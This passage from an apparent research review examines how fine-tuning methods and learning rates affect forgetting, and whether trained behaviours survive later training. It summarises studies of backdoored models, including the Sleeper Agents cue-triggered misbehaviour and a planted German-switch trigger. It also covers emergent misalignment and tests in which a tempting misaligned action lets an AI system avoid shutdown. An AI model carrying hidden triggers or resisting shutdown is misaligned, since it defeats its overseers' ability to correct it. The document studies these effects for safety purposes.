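For every method, the SDFT team picked the settings with the best validation score on the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that this choice caused much of the forgetting. Liu and colleagues raised a similar objection to the claim that LoRA protects earlier abilities.

On tool use with Qwen2.5-7B, they compared SFT at a learning rate of 0.00005 and batch size 64 with SFT at 0.00001 and batch size 16. The lower-rate run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. Much of that benefit was in instruction following, where the original model scored 73.3%, the lower-rate run 69.9% and the higher-rate run 40.1%. Their SDFT run matched the higher-rate SFT run on tool use and kept 0.85 points more of the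 earlier abilities than the lower-rate one.

They then repeated only part of the training sequence, chemistry followed by tool use, because they had no access to the medical data. With SFT at a learning rate of 0.00005 throughout, the model learned tool use but lost much of its chemistry. When they changed only the tool-use stage to the gentler settings, the model kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as with SDFT. In a longer sequence, the model learned chemistry, tool use and US bar exam questions in turn through SFT without severe forgetting.

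Joshi and colleagues also revisited the experiments of Chen and colleagues. These are the changes in points on the new task and, after the slash, on earlier abilities:

| Model and new task | SFT, settings from the earlier code | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
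| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Gentler SFT settings prevent most of the forgetting in all four cases, though GRPO still causes less forgetting in the 1-billion-parameter model. Joshi and colleagues tuned only SFT, so GRPO might do better than the table shows if it were tuned too.

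Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, which reduced forgetting but left the model short of the best score on the new task, even after ten passes. Batch size may explain part of the difference, because they used batches of 64 or 128 examples, while the gentler runs used 16 or 32 and so made several times as many updates per pass. Their low-rate test also used responses from the original model instead of a stronger one.

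### Choosing settings fairly

For their main comparison, Joshi and colleagues tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT, and twice as many runs for SDFT because it has an extra setting. They chose the run with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in earlier abilities, averaged over nine tests. They repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model and slightly fewer settings. The table gives the gain on the new task and the loss of earlier abilities, in points:

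| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chemistry | 26.5 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tool use | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bar exam | 19.9 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 3.0 |

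SDFT and SFT perform similarly on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam at both model sizes. With the acceptable loss capped at 3 points, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 18.5 points on the bar exam with SDFT and 7.3 with SFT. So careful tuning narrows the gap a lot but does not always close it.

SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. As the rate rose, forgetting went from mild to severe more gradually, and the worst losses were usually smaller. A developer who tries only a few settings is therefore less likely to damage a model with SDFT. But choosing the SDFT run with the best bar-exam score raised that score by 0.1 points and reduced earlier ability by another 3.1 points.

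The reply is weaker against *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues compared whole frontiers there and included SFT runs with learning rates as low as 0.00001 and batches as small as 16. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat that comparison with RL or use the 3-billion-parameter model. The two sets of results do conflict on chemistry at 7 and 14 billion parameters, where *RL's Razor* reports that high accuracy always came with substantial forgetting. Joshi and colleagues say that they had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting reported in the SDFT paper, even when they chose settings only for the new task, and that they do not know why.

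The KL account could still be correct despite these results. Gentle SFT may cause little forgetting because it shifts the model's responses less, as SFT with specially chosen labels did in the toy problem. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and several measures of weight change, but none of these distinguished the runs that forgot badly from those that didn't. They do not report KL from the original model, which would be the obvious next measurement.

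### Other evidence on both sides

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have responded directly to Joshi and colleagues, but several other experiments bear on the dispute. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) report the best-controlled one. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and varied the source of the responses, the direction of the KL and the learning rate one at a time. Comparisons between SFT and RL usually change the source of the responses, the loss and the amount of feedback all at once.

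The learning rate had the largest effect on forgetting. At a rate of 0.00001, the average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points, whoever wrote the training responses. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer comparison of learning rates on number puzzles, training on the teacher's responses caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy training in nearly every matched comparison, but on-policy training helped the student with puzzles harder than those in training.

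*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) gives some evidence against the view that more on-policy data is always safer. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on chemistry, its earlier abilities fell by about 6.6 points with off-policy training, 4.5 with on-policy self-distillation, and only 1.4 with a mixture in which the teacher wrote some of the tokens in the student's responses. With Qwen3-4B, all the methods preserved earlier abilities about equally well, so the choice of method may matter less for some newer models.

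The stream of responses from RL can cause forgetting too. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes SFT on successful responses collected during an RL run. Models forgot more during training when they were trained on the responses in their original order than in shuffled order.

Joshi and Piskorz and their colleagues make a good case that the learning rate explains much of the forgetting that others blamed on off-policy data. On-policy training still seems to have some advantage, mainly in small models, on tasks that require a large change, and for developers who cannot test many settings. Most of the evidence comes from full fine-tuning, and Joshi and colleagues list low-rank training as an open question.

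### Skills and behavioral rules

Most of these experiments teach skills, such as chemistry and tool use, rather than rules, such as asking for the order number. Instruction-following tests come closest to testing such a rule, but their prompts include the instruction.

The retention tests say more about behavior, because Joshi and colleagues included refusals of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B for the runs chosen to balance gain and retention:

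| Training | Instruction following | Jailbreak resistance | Harmful requests | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 21.5% | 77.2% | 60.1% |
| Chemistry, SFT | 64.2% | 18.0% | 75.1% | 65.9% |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 57.7% | 13.4% | 73.0% | 62.2% |
| Tool use, SFT | 65.8% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 58.5% |
| Tool use, SDFT | 60.6% | 15.8% | 74.3% | 63.8% |
| Bar exam, SFT | 50.4% | 10.7% | 65.2% | 45.4% |
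| Bar exam, SDFT | 50.0% | 11.8% | 70.9% | 55.1% |

After SFT on chemistry, the average score on nine tests fell by only 1.4 points, but instruction following fell by 9 points, partly offset in the average by a gain in coding. Jailbreak resistance fell in all of these runs and in all six at 14 billion parameters. On chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved this resistance better than SDFT at both sizes. Therefore, neither on-policy training nor choosing settings by an average score reliably protects a model's existing behavioral rules.

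At high learning rates, scores fell far more on tests that require a written reply than on multiple-choice tests. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the highest rate lowered written-test scores by about 20 to 49 points and multiple-choice scores by 3 to 8. A company should therefore evaluate its assistant on written replies.

Researchers have also begun to use self-distillation to teach rules directly. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes a teacher model with a written safety policy in its prompt and a student model that learns to comply with the policy without seeing it. A company could use the same method to teach its instruction to ask for the order number, without writing any demonstrations.

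In SDFT, students sometimes copied phrases like "Based on the text", which made sense only for the teacher, whose prompt contained extra text. SDFT fixed this by leaving the first few tokens of each reply out of the loss. This could remove most of the training signal for a rule about asking for the order number, because an assistant often decides whether to ask in those first few tokens.

For a simple rule and a model that already converses well, SFT with a low learning rate and small batches is the cheaper method to try first. Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with a batch size of 16, then lowering the learning rate if scores on earlier abilities fall by more than 2 points and raising it if they don't. On their three tasks, this took four runs instead of 21 and found the best settings for two of the tasks. Three of the nine retention tests, covering general knowledge, math and harmful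 requests, were enough to reach the same choices. The company would need to add tests for any other rules its assistant already follows.

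## Whether an installed behavior survives later training

A company usually trains its assistant more than once. After teaching it to ask for order numbers, the company may train it on a new product catalogue, a friendlier tone or new customer conversations, and any of these could make it ask less reliably.

### Install, train on something else, measure again

Researchers usually study persistence by installing a behavior, measuring it, training the model on other data, and then measuring the behavior again. The result depends heavily on whether the other data contradicts the behavior, as old refund transcripts might, or is unrelated to it, like a product catalogue.

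The design also needs a control, because later training can change the score by itself. Here is an invented example:

| Asks for the order number | Before catalogue training | After catalogue training |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant trained on the rule | 95% | 70% |
| Assistant never trained on the rule | 20% | 40% |

The trained assistant's lead over the untrained one fell from 75 points to 30, so only 40% of the original training's effect is left. The first row alone makes it seem that about three-quarters of the behavior survived.

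### A triggered behavior under clean training

Souly and colleagues tested persistence in Pythia-6.9B, the model they had taught to switch from English to German after a cue. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and added examples containing the cue until it worked almost every time. Then they removed those examples and continued training on ordinary text for at least 1,700 more steps.

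The switch faded slowly. As it faded, the model saw more than 1.7 million ordinary examples, at 1,024 per step, whereas in related runs it had learned the switch from about four batches of triggered examples. The slow decline makes sense because ordinary text almost never contains the cue, so training on it does little to change the model's response to the cue.

How fast the behavior declined depended on how the researchers had mixed in the triggered examples. They tried three mixtures, which differed in how often a batch contained such examples and how many it contained, and all three initially produced a nearly perfect switch. One version then declined sooner than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depended on when they were measured. Souly and colleagues don't draw a general rule from these three cases. Still, two assistants that both ask for the order number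 99% of the time right after training may not retain the behavior equally well.

This experiment used more pretraining text, not the instruction and safety training that a developer would normally do next. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether behaviors survive that kind of training as inconclusive. They cite 2024 work in which a gibberish-producing behavior planted in pretraining survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

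### Sleeper agents and model size

The best-known evidence that model size affects persistence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to misbehave only when a cue was present, then gave them safety training. The conditional behavior survived the safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The result is nearly three years old, and the models were much weaker than current ones. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison across several sizes.

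This result also appears to conflict with the rebound experiments by Ji and colleagues, where larger models lost a trained behavior faster. The later training data may explain the difference. Ji and colleagues trained directly against the behavior, and larger models may have learned the opposite faster. Safety training without the cue includes no examples of how to respond when the cue appears. A larger model may be better at telling prompts with the cue from prompts without it, and so learn to behave safely only when the cue is absent. This is only a guess, but someone could test it by taking small and large models with the same installed behavior and training them on data that contradicts the behavior and on unrelated data.

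If the guess is right, a large assistant would keep the order-number rule longer than a small one during catalogue training, but lose it sooner when trained on transcripts that break the rule.

### Demonstrations and documents

So far, the examples of the order-number rule have been demonstrations, which are conversations where an assistant follows the rule. A company could instead train on documents that describe the behavior, such as articles reporting that its assistant always asks for the order number first.

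*Alignment midtraining for animals* compares the two approaches for compassion toward animals. The researchers used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on roughly 2,500 examples of either kind. The documents were reports and policy papers that presented concern for animal welfare as a normal part of good decisions. The demonstrations were questions with compassionate answers. Both models then had further training on general instructions that had nothing to do with animals. A judge model graded their answers to 26 questions about situations involving animals:

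| Trained on | Before later training | After 2,500 general examples | After 5,000 general examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Demonstrations | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Difference | 36.4 points | 6.2 points | 0.5 points |

The documents had a much larger effect at first, but after training on 5,000 unrelated examples the two models were nearly equal. The paper's list of contributions claims that the increase in compassion survives later fine-tuning, which these results don't seem to support. The abstract more accurately reports that the advantage disappears.

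The demonstration model's score rose by 11 points during general instruction training on data with no mention of animals. Such training evidently improves scores on this test, perhaps by making answers more thorough. The comparison did not include a model without animal training, so we can't tell whether either approach left a lasting effect.

The documents also gave the model 27 times as many tokens about compassion to learn from (5.12 million, against 0.19 million for the demonstrations), because the demonstrations' answers were short and the loss excluded their questions. The documents might therefore do better even if they taught less per token.

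Another experiment in the paper did include a control, a model trained on documents about urban density. The animal-welfare model scored significantly higher than the control on a 15-question test of compassion toward humans, whom the animal documents never mentioned, and still did after later instruction training. Some effect of the animal documents may therefore have survived, although the paper reports many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

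In a third experiment, supervised fine-tuning on general instructions greatly reduced compassion, while reinforcement learning with a reward for general helpfulness did not. This fits the evidence that on-policy training tends to change a model less. A company that has taught its assistant a rule might therefore preserve more of it if the next round of training is on-policy.

### Documents in pretraining

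Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that installed behavior persisted much better with far more data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. Another model's training text included a similar share of documents about AI systems that behave badly.

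Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned but tempting, such as a way for an AI system to avoid being shut down. The model with no added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the positive documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions about scenarios the documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with two passes over 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. Afterward, with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% without added documents and 9% with the positive ones. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25, although the two measurements used different prompts.

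Other effects of pretraining did not last as well. Before post-training, the model with documents about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions 51% of the time, but afterward it chose them less often than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behavior early on may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. Post-training also removed most of the differences between the models in personality traits such as narcissism.

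Installing the behavior late worked nearly as well as installing it throughout pretraining. When the positive documents appeared only in the last 1% of base training, the post-trained model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout pretraining. Late installation used about a tenth as many tokens of these documents.

Tice and colleagues trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming to see whether the models would return toward their pretrained behavior. Misalignment generally stayed where it had been at the end of post-training. They note that the elasticity account by Ji and colleagues predicts such a return and that they saw none. However, the test is rather weak for the model without added documents, because post-training had lowered its misalignment rate by only about 11 points and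 even a full return would have been small.

In a separate test, the positive documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment when the models were later trained on narrow harmful data.

It is unclear why the behavior lasted here and faded in the animal study. The amount of data seems a more likely reason than the order of training. Even the late-stage version in Tice and colleagues' work used 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, about 100 times as many as the animal study. A company with 500 conversations is much closer to the animal study in the amount of data it has. *Alignment midtraining for animals* proposes that order matters, since its documents went into a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Order can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's reinforcement learning experiment started from a base model and supervised fine-tuning still removed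 much of the effect.

### Behaviors that later training brings out

Earlier training can also have effects that no test detects until the model is trained again. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B were first trained on 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two habits. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. After this stage, the models showed almost no sign of either habit.

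The models were then trained on question-and-response pairs that demonstrated only one habit, such as the rubber-duck style. The other habit also appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions about it, depending on the character and the model. Without the documents, the same demonstrations never produced the other habit.

The result depended heavily on which behavior the later training taught. Qwen3.5-9B was also trained on similar behaviors that the documents did not describe, such as preferring eagles when the character preferred owls. It learned these perfectly, but the character's second habit appeared in at most 10% of answers. The way the researchers had the documents written may have contributed to this. For the character who likes owls and acacia trees, they told the document writer that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Ordinary documents would rarely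 state such a connection outright.

The links also formed chains. When a second set of documents described a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, training on the rubber-duck style led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers to the relevant questions, even though no document had mentioned the duck style and whisky together.

Suppose a company trains its assistant on internal documents about a former support team that always asked for the order number and also talked customers out of refunds. The assistant might behave normally at first, but when the company later trains it to ask for order numbers, it could start discouraging refunds too, even though no conversation in that later training does so.

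An easy check is to prompt for one habit and look for the other. When instructed to show the first habit, Qwen3.5-9B showed the second in 45% to 56% of answers after the document training, while the original model showed it in none. A developer who already knows which habit to worry about can also train against it beforehand, which reduced the second habit to zero for all three characters.

These experiments do not show how long such a link lasts, because the demonstrations came directly after the documents and nobody tested a long stretch of unrelated training in between.

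### How easily training reverses emergent misalignment

Askin and colleagues found that emergent misalignment is easy to remove, even though it spreads widely from narrow data. They used LoRA to misalign models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, training each on one of 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or summaries of sports articles. The misaligned Llama models gave misaligned answers to about 83% of one set of test prompts. The researchers then merged the adapter into the weights and trained a new one on good answers from one of the 12 combinations.

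One pass through 4,100 good examples, or about 256 weight updates, reduced misalignment to near zero in most cases. The good examples could cover a different subject from the bad ones. Careful summaries of sports articles, for instance, could repair a model that had learned to give dangerous medical advice. Installing the misalignment had taken the same number of examples with the same settings, so removing it was no harder than creating it. Removal may have needed far fewer updates, but the published rates come from the end of each run and don't show how many.

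Training misaligned models on a well-behaved teacher's responses to harmless requests also brought them close to their original level of alignment. This worked even when the student trained on misaligned text, as long as an aligned teacher supplied the probabilities for each token. By contrast, a misaligned teacher made an aligned student only partly misaligned. Askin and colleagues suggest the difference comes from the extensive safety training all these models had received earlier. This explanation would also fit the quick recovery Huang and colleagues saw after harmful training.

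A few hundred updates undid a broad change in how the model answers, while the German switch, a narrow response to a rare cue, was still fading after 1,700. The good answers directly replaced bad ones in ordinary conversation, but the clean text never contained the cue. Later training has many chances to change a behavior that shows up everywhere. The order-number rule applies to every refund conversation, so later customer-service data would probably affect it much more than it would affect a triggered behavior.

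### Suppressed or erased

If the assistant stops asking for the order number after catalogue training, the rule may be gone from its weights, or it may still be there but suppressed. The company would need to teach an erased rule again, but it might recover a suppressed one with a better prompt or a few examples.

Kotha and colleagues (2024) argued that fine-tuning often changes which task a model infers from a prompt without erasing its ability to do the old one, and that a different prompt can recover that ability. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that brief training on a few old examples could undo some apparent forgetting, which they called spurious forgetting. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, likewise cautioned that a lower score after training may mean only that the test no longer elicits the model's knowledge.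 They saw models specialized in programming answer a simple question about US presidents and then go on to write code. Adding a few examples to the prompt reduced the problem.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured suppression and erasure separately. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like "sofa" and "couch" in English. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of the expansions, and tested whether the models still produced the other half and whether they still understood it.

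The deleted expansions' share of the models' output soon fell from about 50% to nearly zero. But when a deleted expansion appeared in a prompt, the models still treated it as equivalent to the others and predicted the next token correctly. This ability began to decline only after orders of magnitude more training.

The time to suppress an expansion was inversely proportional to the learning rate η, and the time to lose the understanding was inversely proportional to its square. A simple argument explains the difference. With Adam, each update moves a weight by roughly η. Updates that all push the same way cover a distance of ηt in t steps, while random ones cover only about η√t. To travel a distance d, the two kinds of movement therefore need

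$$t_{\text{directed}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

If the directed movement takes 100 steps, the random movement takes about 10,000. On this account, fine-tuning suppresses a behavior by pushing steadily against it, while the underlying representations degrade as noise accumulates.

Halving the learning rate doubles the time the new data take to have their effect and quadruples the time the old behavior underneath takes to erode. So if a company stops training as soon as the new data have had their effect, a lower rate should leave more of the old behavior intact. This may partly explain why Joshi and colleagues could preserve an earlier chemistry skill by using gentler settings for the next task. Luo and colleagues also found that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the erosion, while weight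 decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly, sped it up.

They report a similar separation in a model that learned two languages and was then trained on only one. In both cases, though, the suppressed behavior came from pretraining, and a rule installed with 500 conversations may be much less firmly established.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

A score that drops during later training can recover as that training continues. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on facts about two groups of fictitious people, A and B, and then on facts about new people whose answers resembled those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed almost immediately. It partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although group A never reappeared in the data, and then declined slowly and permanently.

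Their explanation is that every fact's internal representation shares some structure with all the others. If α measures how much they share, and δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts, then each old representation h moves at first according to

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

Training on new facts shifts the model's outputs for all the old facts in the same way, toward the kind of answer the new data contain. The model then gives wrong answers for the old facts, but the differences between its outputs for them survive. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift makes its predictions of them worse, so training reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored the old facts.

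When the new answers resembled those of both groups, recall of both declined slowly and steadily, without collapsing or recovering. The content of the later data therefore determined the kind of forgetting.

Palit and colleagues studied facts, and nobody has shown that the same holds for rules. If it does, training on a catalogue in which every reply opens with a product description might make the assistant open all its replies that way, which would hide the order-number question without erasing it. The company could easily misjudge the damage if it tested only one checkpoint.

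The most direct evidence that later training suppresses behavior installed by fine-tuning comes from Huang and colleagues, whose models relearned lost safe behavior faster the more safety training they had previously received. *CapTrack* also suggests suppression, since it found that DPO restored some of the default behavior lost in supervised fine-tuning.

The company can run a similar test by retraining its assistant on, say, 20 of the original refund conversations and doing the same with an assistant that never learned the rule. If the first learns much faster, part of the rule was still there, and a small refresher after each new round of training may be enough to restore it.

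### Persistence after LoRA and full fine-tuning

No study so far seems to have installed the same behavior with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, given both models the same later training, and measured how much of the behavior each one kept.

Comparing the existing experiments can't show how much the training method affects persistence. The realignment runs and the animal study used only LoRA, while Tice and colleagues installed their behavior by pretraining whole models. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so the method could account for all of the difference in persistence or none of it.

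The closest thing to a comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning comes from Shuttleworth and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence and found that it lost performance on earlier tasks faster with LoRA. But they used the same method at every stage, so the LoRA models may have done worse either because LoRA had installed the earlier tasks less durably or because the later LoRA training did more damage. The tasks were also text classification, which is very different from following a rule in conversations.

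The company could separate these explanations by training four versions of the assistant. Two would learn the order-number rule through LoRA and two through full fine-tuning, and all four should ask for the number equally often before the next stage. The company would then train one of each pair on the catalogue with LoRA and the other with full fine-tuning, at a learning rate suited to each method. If the two assistants that learned the rule through LoRA lose more of it whichever method is used for the catalogue, then LoRA installs the rule less durably. The experiment would take little compute at 8 billion parameters, and repeating it at two or three other sizes would also show whether the pattern in *Sleeper Agents* holds for an ordinary rule.
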